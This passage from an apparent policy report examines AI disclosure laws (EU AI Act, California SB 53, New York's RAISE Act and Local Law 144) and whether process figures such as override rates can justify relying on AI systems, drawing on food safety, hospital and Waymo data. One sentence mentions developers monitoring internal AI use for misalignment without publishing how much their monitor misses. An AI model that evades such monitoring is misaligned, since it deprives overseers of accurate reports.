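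An ordinary wrong decision will rarely count as a serious incident, which the Act defines as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The housing agency's estimated 120 wrongful refusals would probably qualify only if they amounted to something like unlawful discrimination. For medical devices, and for developers such as banks that have equivalent reporting duties under other laws, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights.

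The time limits also depend on someone noticing the incident. In the EU the deadline runs from the day the developer or deployer becomes aware of it, and in New York from when the developer determines that one has occurred. An agency that re-reviews 500 refusals a quarter may discover a discriminatory pattern and have to report it. Without those reviews it would have nothing to report, so a low number of reported incidents could mean either that the system is safe or that its owner isn't checking for problems.

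### What developers of the most capable models must publish

The EU, California and New York each have rules for the developers of the most capable models, but the rules differ on which information goes to officials and which goes to the public.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate and reduce that risk. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Developers that do not sign must still comply with the Act. Following a harmonised standard would give a developer a legal presumption of compliance, which signing the Code does not, but as of October 2026 the Commission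 had not requested a standard for general-purpose models.

SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the final version closely follows SB 53.

| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
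|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary, but the duties behind it have applied since August 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| What developers publish | Summaries of their safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Their safety framework, and a report with each new model | Their safety framework |
| What only officials receive | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports |
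| Outside review | Required, with exceptions | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, under the Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California requires more disclosure to the public than the EU, which requires more disclosure to officials. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish its framework, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous and how it responds. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the complete version for five years. With each new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require it to use any.

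Signatories of the EU Code must involve qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they searched early and found no suitable evaluators. The second exception matters because evaluators are scarce. The AI Office receives a full report on the model, including the evaluation results and the reasons the risk was considered acceptable, but the public may see only a summary.

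None of the three specifies a test or a number that every developer must publish. A developer can write that it "monitors internal use for signs of misalignment" without giving the share of misbehaviour that its monitor misses. SB 53 does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so California can penalise a developer that chooses to publish a figure and gives a false one. The risk of a penalty makes a published figure more credible than a claim in an advertisement, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise leaving figures out.

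For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, a 3% penalty is €1.2 billion, while the penalty in California is $1 million for a violation. The California penalty would hardly matter financially, but it could still deter a company that fears the publicity of a lawsuit.

### Federal moves against state laws

President Trump has tried to get rid of state AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. The order cited Colorado's law as an example. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to replace state rules on AI development with a national framework. The Justice Department then joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's original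 law, weeks before the state replaced it.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. SB 53 binds developers, and the RAISE Act will from January, unless Congress overrides these laws or a court blocks them.

The order's main argument is that 50 different sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups. This is a stronger objection to Colorado's law, which covers many ordinary businesses, than to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, whose main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. New York also copied much of California's approach, so a developer can use largely the same framework in both states. A single federal law would be simpler still, but if it overrode the state laws without its own publication requirement, the public would lose access to the frameworks that SB 53 has made available.

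### Submitting to an audit

Most listed high-risk systems in the EU will not need an outside audit. Developers of credit, recruitment and benefits systems assess their own compliance and sign a declaration. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, as do products for which safety law already requires one, such as many medical devices. If the AI Office supervises a system that needs outside assessment, it arranges this through a notified body and the developer pays.

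Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, writes in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that notified bodies able to assess a product under several EU laws at once remain scarce. The amendments let notified bodies apply once for approval under both the AI Act and product law, but this helps only if enough qualified bodies apply.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer must have had the tool independently audited for bias within the past year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use without an audit counts as a separate violation.

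The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so under that law an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

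The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool chose the right people. A tool that picked candidates at random would score close to 1. In some cases an employer may rely on an audit that pooled data from several of the vendor's customers, so the published ratio may not describe that employer's applicants.

### What happened when New York City made employers publish

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit summaries from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

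These numbers do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because some did not use automated tools and others used tools that the law does not cover. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if its output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or can overrule a human decision. An employer that gives a recruiter the final say can often conclude that its tool is not covered, and it does not have to disclose this conclusion. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell a violation from an exemption.

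The New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. When the auditors made test calls about such tools to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls did not reach the right department. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors identified at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies.

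The two complaints are poor evidence that employers obeyed the law, because candidates who receive no notice don't know that a tool has screened them and wouldn't know to complain. The 17 instances are only potential violations, but the department found just one at the same companies, which suggests that it was not looking hard enough.

An employer with a bad ratio also has a reason not to publish it, because it could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination, which might cost far more than the city's fines. If many employers reason this way, the published audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are, for the same reason that an exit clause makes published assessments look too favourable.

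Mandatory publication can work better when companies cannot decide for themselves whether the rule covers them. Every company with a permit to test self-driving cars in California has to report, as does every health insurer under the federal rule on prior authorisation, so officials can see who has not reported. The EU lets a developer decide that its recruitment tool is exempt, but the developer must still register the tool in the EU's database and name the exemption. This leaves a record of the decision, unlike New York's law. But private employers do not register, so an outsider still cannot list the companies that use a tool.

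### Which laws require a figure

| Law | What the organisation must provide | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: instructions for use | Accuracy in testing | A performance figure, but not from actual use |
| EU AI Act: logs, rights assessments, registration | Records and descriptions | Documents |
| EU AI Act: serious incidents | Reports of individual events | Outcomes, without a rate |
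| EU Code of Practice | Frameworks and model reports with test results | Documents that contain figures of the developer's choice |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Frameworks and incident reports | Documents, and outcomes without a rate |
| Colorado's law | Notices, explanations and records | Documents |
| Local Law 144 | Selection rates and impact ratios | Figures for who was selected, not for errors |
| California's rules for self-driving cars | Mileage, collisions and system failures | Outcome and process figures |
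| US prior authorisation rule | Approvals, denials and appeals | Process figures |

Only the last two require figures from actual use that a reader could turn into rates over time, and neither is a general AI law. Regulators of cars and health insurance can name in advance which events matter, such as a collision or a denied treatment. A general law has to cover credit scoring, exam marking and border control, and it is hard to name one event that means the same thing in all three.

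That difficulty does not explain why the laws omit process figures. Escalation, override and overturn rates are calculated the same way in a bank as in a housing agency, and a deployer that keeps proper logs can calculate them at little expense. Legislators could require deployers to report the counts behind these rates to a regulator and let sector-specific guidance define an error. But an agency could then lower its override rate by discouraging caseworkers from objecting. Regulators could limit this by also requiring that a random sample of decisions be reviewed again, which would be more expensive.

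### Objections from both sides

Raposo considers the EU Act overregulation and the new dates a way of buying time. A developer that could not comply because no standard existed may still be waiting for one in December 2027, and standards meant for both hospitals and police forces may not suit either. Raposo also argues that complex rules favour companies with enough lawyers and money to handle them. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the law firm Noerr, similarly concludes that the amendments fall short of their aim of promoting innovation.

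Under the amendments, smaller companies can use a simplified form for their technical documentation and face lower maximum fines. They still have to test their systems and decide which accuracy metric to declare without a standard to follow.

Civil society groups object to the same amendments for the opposite reason. *The AI Omnibus*, AlgorithmWatch's summary of a joint analysis with Amnesty International, European Digital Rights and others, argues that delaying safeguards delays accountability for AI systems already used in workplaces, public services and policing. The groups also object that developers now publish less about systems they consider exempt, and that AI in machinery has moved to rules written mainly for physical safety, although it can also set the pace of work and monitor workers. They fear that companies will treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken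 it.

Both sides blame the missing standards but draw different conclusions. Raposo takes them as a sign that the Act's design is faulty. AlgorithmWatch and its partners think the Commission should have finished the standards and supported enforcement instead of reopening the law. The dispute is hard to settle without knowing what the duties cost and how many errors they prevent, and the high-risk requirements have not yet applied to any system. New York City's law has a longer record, which gives some support to each side. Employers had to pay for audits that did not measure errors, and most candidates still could not find out whether a tool had screened them.

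## Whether process evidence can justify relying on a system

Laws that required escalation, override and overturn rates would be worth their cost only if the figures helped people decide whether to rely on an AI system. Relying on a system here means acting on its outputs without checking each one, as a bank does when it lets a model refuse loans. The argument that process evidence can justify this has five premises:

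1. Nobody can guarantee how likely a single answer is to be wrong.
2. Outsiders can observe and check process measures.
3. Good process measures go with less harm.
4. Publishing the measures does not break that link.
5. Readers can act on what they learn.

The conclusion is that disclosing such measures can justify relying on a system. The impossibility result for individual guarantees establishes the first premise, so only the other four are in dispute.

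### Premise 2: outsiders can check the process

Food regulators have long judged producers partly by their process, because the safety of the food is hard to measure. Inspectors in American meat plants used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Some meat also had to leave the plant before a laboratory could finish testing it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) uses this case and two others to work out when a government should regulate how firms manage their risks.

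A government can prescribe a technology, set a result that firms must achieve, or require firms to analyse their own risks and plan how to control them. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice depends mainly on how cheaply the government can measure results and how similar the firms are.

| | Firms are similar and change slowly | Firms differ or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Results are cheap to measure | Prescribe a technology or set a result | Set a result |
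| Results are costly to measure | Prescribe a technology | Require planning and records |

The American food rules, known as HACCP, belong in the last cell. Each producer has to list the hazards at every stage, choose the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, and record its measurements and how it corrected problems. Much high-stakes AI belongs there too, because a hospital and a bank use very different systems, developers change them often, and a wrongly refused loan is hard to detect.

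The food rules also show what can go wrong. In the rules' first years, the US Food and Drug Administration could inspect fish processors only once a year, and looked at one product line each time. In about half of these inspections the line was not running, so the inspector could only read the company's paperwork. Three years after the rules began, most fish processors' plans still broke them. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but when it examined 47 plants in depth, it found significant violations in 44. In 42 of those, the hazard analysis was incomplete.

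Coglianese and Lazer see a problem underlying these numbers. Regulators ask firms to plan because firms know their own hazards best, but a firm can also use that knowledge to leave out hazards that an inspector is unlikely to spot.

A defender of the premise can answer that inspectors did find the violations once they looked properly. AI systems are also easier to inspect after the event than fish plants, because an auditor can rerun a system on past loan applications but can't go back and watch fish being cut. This reply works for claims about counts and rates if the auditor gets the records. It is weaker for vaguer claims, such as that a company "manages AI risk well". Coglianese and Lazer warn that where results are hard to measure, good management may be hard to define as well.

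### Premise 3: good process measures go with less harm

Hospitals offer a large test of this premise because researchers can compare process scores with death rates across thousands of them. *Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction* (Bradley, Herrin, Elbel et al., 2006) compared 962 hospitals' scores on standard measures of heart attack care, such as how many patients received aspirin, with their rates of death within 30 days. The death rates covered patients aged 66 or older and were adjusted for how ill the patients were. Better scores on some measures went with lower death rates, but the scores together explained only 6.0% of the variation in death rates between hospitals.

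A second study from the same year, *Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates* (2006), covered 3,657 hospitals and added heart failure and pneumonia. Patients at the top-ranked hospitals did only slightly better than those at the lowest-ranked, according to California Healthline's *Hospital Mortality Rates Differ Little Despite Rankings*. A Harvard team's findings for the same three conditions were more favourable to the measures. High scores were associated with 7% to 15% lower odds of death, according to the Commonwealth Fund's summary. If 15% of patients die at a low-scoring hospital, 13% to 14% would die at a high-scoring one.

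These findings are compatible. A patient would probably prefer the high-scoring hospital, but would be wrong to infer much from the score. Comparisons between hospitals at one time also don't establish that the measured treatment saved the extra lives, since a hospital that consistently gives aspirin may also have better nurses. In a French study, *Hospital quality measures*, Ngantcha, Le-Pogam and colleagues (2017) note that the associations differ strongly from one study to another.

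A treatment can be useful even if its use correlates only weakly with outcomes. If nearly every hospital gives aspirin, aspirin cannot explain why some hospitals have more deaths than others, even if it saves lives in all of them. Process rules also look better when outcomes are compared over time. After the HACCP rules began, the Department of Agriculture found 10% to 60% less salmonella, depending on the meat product, and the main bacterial illnesses from food fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that these comparisons do not control for other causes. For example, Massachusetts credited its planning law with part of an 87% fall in toxic emissions, but many New England states without such a law also did better than the national average.

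Nobody seems to have run a study of this size on AI systems' escalation or override rates, but arithmetic is enough to rule out the premise for some of them. Two of the invented systems discussed earlier each escalated 20% of their cases, yet one left eight times as many wrong decisions in place. The premise is far more plausible for measures close to the harm, and some of these don't need a large study to support them. Reviewers who miss most planted errors, for example, will also miss most real errors of similar difficulty.

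### Premise 4: publication does not break the link

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control behaviour. Werner, Bradlow and Asch (2008) make a distinction that helps predict when this will happen. A hospital's process score may correlate with better results because the measured activity helps patients, or because it is a marker of other good qualities that nobody measures. Pressure to raise the score is useful in the first case, but in the second a hospital can raise its score without acquiring those other qualities.

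Suppose careful loan officers spend longer on each file, so a long reading time is a sign of care. If the bank starts to publish the average reading time, it becomes a less reliable sign, because an officer can raise the average by leaving a file open without reading it.

The longest dispute about this premise concerns heart surgery. In 1989, New York began collecting data on deaths after coronary bypass operations. It began publishing death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were, for each hospital in December 1990 and for each surgeon in 1992. Edward Hannan and colleagues (1994) followed all 57,187 patients who had this operation alone between 1989 and 1992. The actual death rate fell from 3.52% to 2.78%. Because the recorded severity of illness rose, the adjusted rate fell further, from 4.17% to 2.45%, or by 41%.

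Critics suspected that surgeons had started to avoid the sickest patients. This invented example shows how that could lower a published death rate while more people die:

| | Before | After surgeons decline 50 very sick patients |
|---|---|---|
| Healthier patients who have surgery | 900, of whom 18 die | 900, of whom 18 die |
| Very sick patients who have surgery | 100, of whom 12 die | 50, of whom 6 die |
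| Very sick patients who go without | None | 50, of whom 10 die |
| Death rate after surgery | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Deaths among all 1,000 patients | 30 | 34 |

When surgeons choose healthier patients, adjusting their results for illness corrects the bias only if the records contain everything the surgeon can see. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes another in which 66% of New York's heart surgeons said they would be less likely to perform a high-risk bypass than an equally risky repair of a torn aorta, whose results the state did not report.

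Dranove and colleagues looked for the effect in the records of about 1.8 million elderly American heart attack patients from 1987 to 1994. They chose heart attack patients because surgeons cannot select who is in that group, so it includes the patients whom surgeons turned away. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania, which had similar report cards, with changes in other states over the same years.

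Bypass surgery became more common in the two states, but the whole increase was among healthier patients. Sicker patients, meaning those who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, did worse. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points under one assumption about when the report cards took effect, and did not change significantly under another. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had made patients worse off, at least in the short run.

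Other evidence supports the report cards. Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998), in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, found that deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationwide. Fewer New Yorkers left the state for surgery, and elderly heart attack patients became more likely to have a bypass. This is good evidence against a general loss of access, but operations could still have shifted from sicker to healthier patients. Dranove and colleagues found such a shift alongside a rise in the total number of operations.

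It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from publishing results. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues, 1997) found that the adjusted death rate in Massachusetts, which did not publish results, fell by 42% between 1990 and 1994. But in *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery*, New Jersey was the only region that started a programme between 1994 and 1999, and the only one whose adjusted death rate fell significantly over those years.

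On balance, surgery in New York probably did get safer, mostly for reasons that other states shared, but publishing death rates probably harmed some of the sickest patients. Changes to the rules can reduce that harm. Leivaditis and colleagues report that surgeons and hospitals became less risk-averse after some states' published death rates began to exclude heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can no longer pump enough blood.

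The problem New York had with published outcomes can affect any figure that an organisation can improve by choosing its cases. For example, a bank could send difficult applicants to a branch whose decisions it does not count. Process measures can also be gamed in another way, because the organisation controls the process and can change it without changing any result.

#### Audits as ritual

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described a failure that, unlike audit-washing, does not require anyone to intend to mislead. When auditors cannot inspect the work itself, they inspect the organisation's system for controlling it. Organisations respond by producing whatever makes them easy to audit, such as policies, sign-offs and minutes. The audit then reassures everyone involved, though the work may not change. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026), which cites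 Power, suggests that more AI regulation may leave organisations with less control.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, found something similar in American employment law. Civil rights statutes did not spell out what employers had to do, so employers created anti-discrimination policies and grievance offices. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argues that judges came to accept these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman and colleagues had earlier examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that this deference had grown (*When Organizations Rule*, 2011). A court could easily do the same with a bank's "human oversight policy", even if the reviewers approved everything.

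Auditors can test the work as well as the paperwork, using planted errors and blind second readings. Counting how many planted errors get through makes it hard for people to follow a process only as a ritual. But these tests cost more than reading a policy, and a company that pays for its own audit will usually prefer the cheaper kind. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, recommends that regulators put less weight on exhaustive reporting and more on building accountability into the decisions of people with authority. For AI, that could mean naming a manager who has to stop the system if too many planted errors get through.

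Premise 4 is therefore false as a general claim, but it can hold for a particular measure if cheating on that measure is harder than improving the work.

### Premise 5: readers can act on what they learn

Disclosure helps only if it makes people rely more on good systems and less on bad ones. A notice that raises trust in every system, or lowers it in every system, fails this test.

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who admitted using AI in their work were trusted less than people who said nothing. Those exposed by someone else lost even more trust, so admitting it was still safer for anyone likely to be caught. But a company that expects nobody to check has a reason to stay silent.

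*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people and found that a certification label made them more willing to trust and use AI, including in high-stakes cases. The survey did not test whether people could tell a deserved label from an undeserved one, which an ordinary reader would have no way to do.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) reported more encouraging results in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants who saw a language model's usual explanations overestimated how likely its answers were to be right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's own confidence, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People can therefore use information about reliability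 if it comes with the answer and in plain words, which is very different from reading a quarterly table of override rates.

None of these experiments tested escalation rates or audit findings. A defender of the premise can add that the readers who act on the evidence need not be the public. *Professional autonomy and surveillance*, a study of English heart surgery, cites research that found patients in general do not use published performance data to choose care. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system* found that a surgeon's or hospital's results did not lead to a later change in market share either. Yet the surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report card, apparently for reasons other than a loss of patients.

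For AI, the equivalent readers are regulators, insurers, hospital buyers and advice centres. They can compare several reports and ask questions, and some of them can cancel a contract. An applicant for housing assistance mostly needs one of them to do this on their behalf. So the premise holds for readers who have both the skill to interpret the figures and the power to act on them.

### The case for outcome figures instead

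A critic could accept all of this and still question the need for process measures, on the grounds that people care about being hurt, not about how often a car needs human help. The critic would require a figure for total harm divided by total use, compare it with the human rate, and let developers choose how to reach a good figure.

Robotaxis are the best example. California has dropped its disengagement reports, but Waymo publishes crash rates for its driverless cars, which had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. It compares these rates with estimates for human drivers in the same cities.

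| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The counts include crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault. They come from reports that companies must file with the federal road-safety regulator, and Waymo lists the report numbers so researchers can repeat the analysis.

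Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists. The human figures rely on police reports, which miss many crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The human rate would be about 2.6 without that correction, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo does not correct the human serious-injury rate for unreported crashes, which if anything favours the human drivers. It also adjusts the human rates to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most, much as New York adjusted for how ill patients were.

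For a passenger deciding whether to get in, this is better evidence than any process measure. It works because injuries in traffic are frequent enough to count, hard to hide, and easy to connect with a particular car. The fleet also produces data quickly, since it now drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo. If a new version of the software caused no serious-injury crashes, the rule of three would put its rate below the human one after about 14 million miles, or less than four weeks.

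Even so, the data quickly become too sparse to answer narrower questions. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would have had about two over that distance, but even at that rate there would be a 15% chance of having none. The Atlanta record alone therefore cannot show that the cars are safer there. Deaths are rarer still. The American rate is a little over one death per 100 million miles, so at that rate only about three would be expected over Waymo's whole record.

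Most high-stakes AI produces far less data. Doctronic's system completed fewer than 600 prescription renewals in nine months. Showing that serious harm follows fewer than 1 renewal in 10,000 would take about 30,000 renewals without serious harm, or more than 37 years at that pace. Someone would also have to notice each harm and trace it to the renewal, but a stroke six months later may have several causes. In lending, the bank has no outcome data for the people it refuses. For catastrophes that an advanced model might cause, the count would stay at zero until the first one happened.

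The critic is right wherever harm is frequent, visible and attributable. In those cases escalation rates are weaker evidence than injury rates, and buyers should say so when a company offers them instead. Elsewhere outcome figures can't be produced in time, and people who refused to look at process evidence would have only the developer's reputation to rely on.

### What survives

The original conclusion would not quite follow even if all the premises were true. Good process measures might be associated with less harm, but the remaining harm can still be too high. If a clinic's reviewers improve and the share of patients who receive a wrong recommendation falls from 8% to 4%, the clinic should probably still not be using the system. Nobody can know whether the remaining harm is acceptable unless someone has measured errors at some point.

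A weaker conclusion does survive. Process evidence can justify continuing to rely on a system, for a defined kind of case, after someone has measured how often it goes wrong there. It needs these conditions:

- **A measured link.** Someone has re-decided a recent random sample from the same version and the same kind of case, so that the process figure has a known error rate behind it.
- **An independent check.** Someone who does not gain from a good figure has compared it with the records.
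- **Figures that expose each other's gaming.** A bank that lowers its escalation rate by escalating too little will report more missed escalations. It should also report how many cases it kept out of the count.
- **A limit set in advance.** The organisation has written down which result would make it stop or restrict the system, and who decides.
- **Time to correct mistakes.** A wrong refusal of a loan can usually wait for an appeal. A wrong dose may not, so using a system to set doses calls for stronger evidence before anyone relies on it.

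Few of the disclosures described so far meet all five. Utah's pilot comes closer than most, but it has no limit set in advance.

Bad process evidence is a stronger reason to stop relying on a system than good process evidence is to rely on it. If a housing agency's reviewers caught 45 of 50 planted errors in spring but only 20 of 50 in autumn, the agency would have enough reason to stop relying on those reviews without waiting for evictions, even though it would not know how many families it had wrongly turned away.
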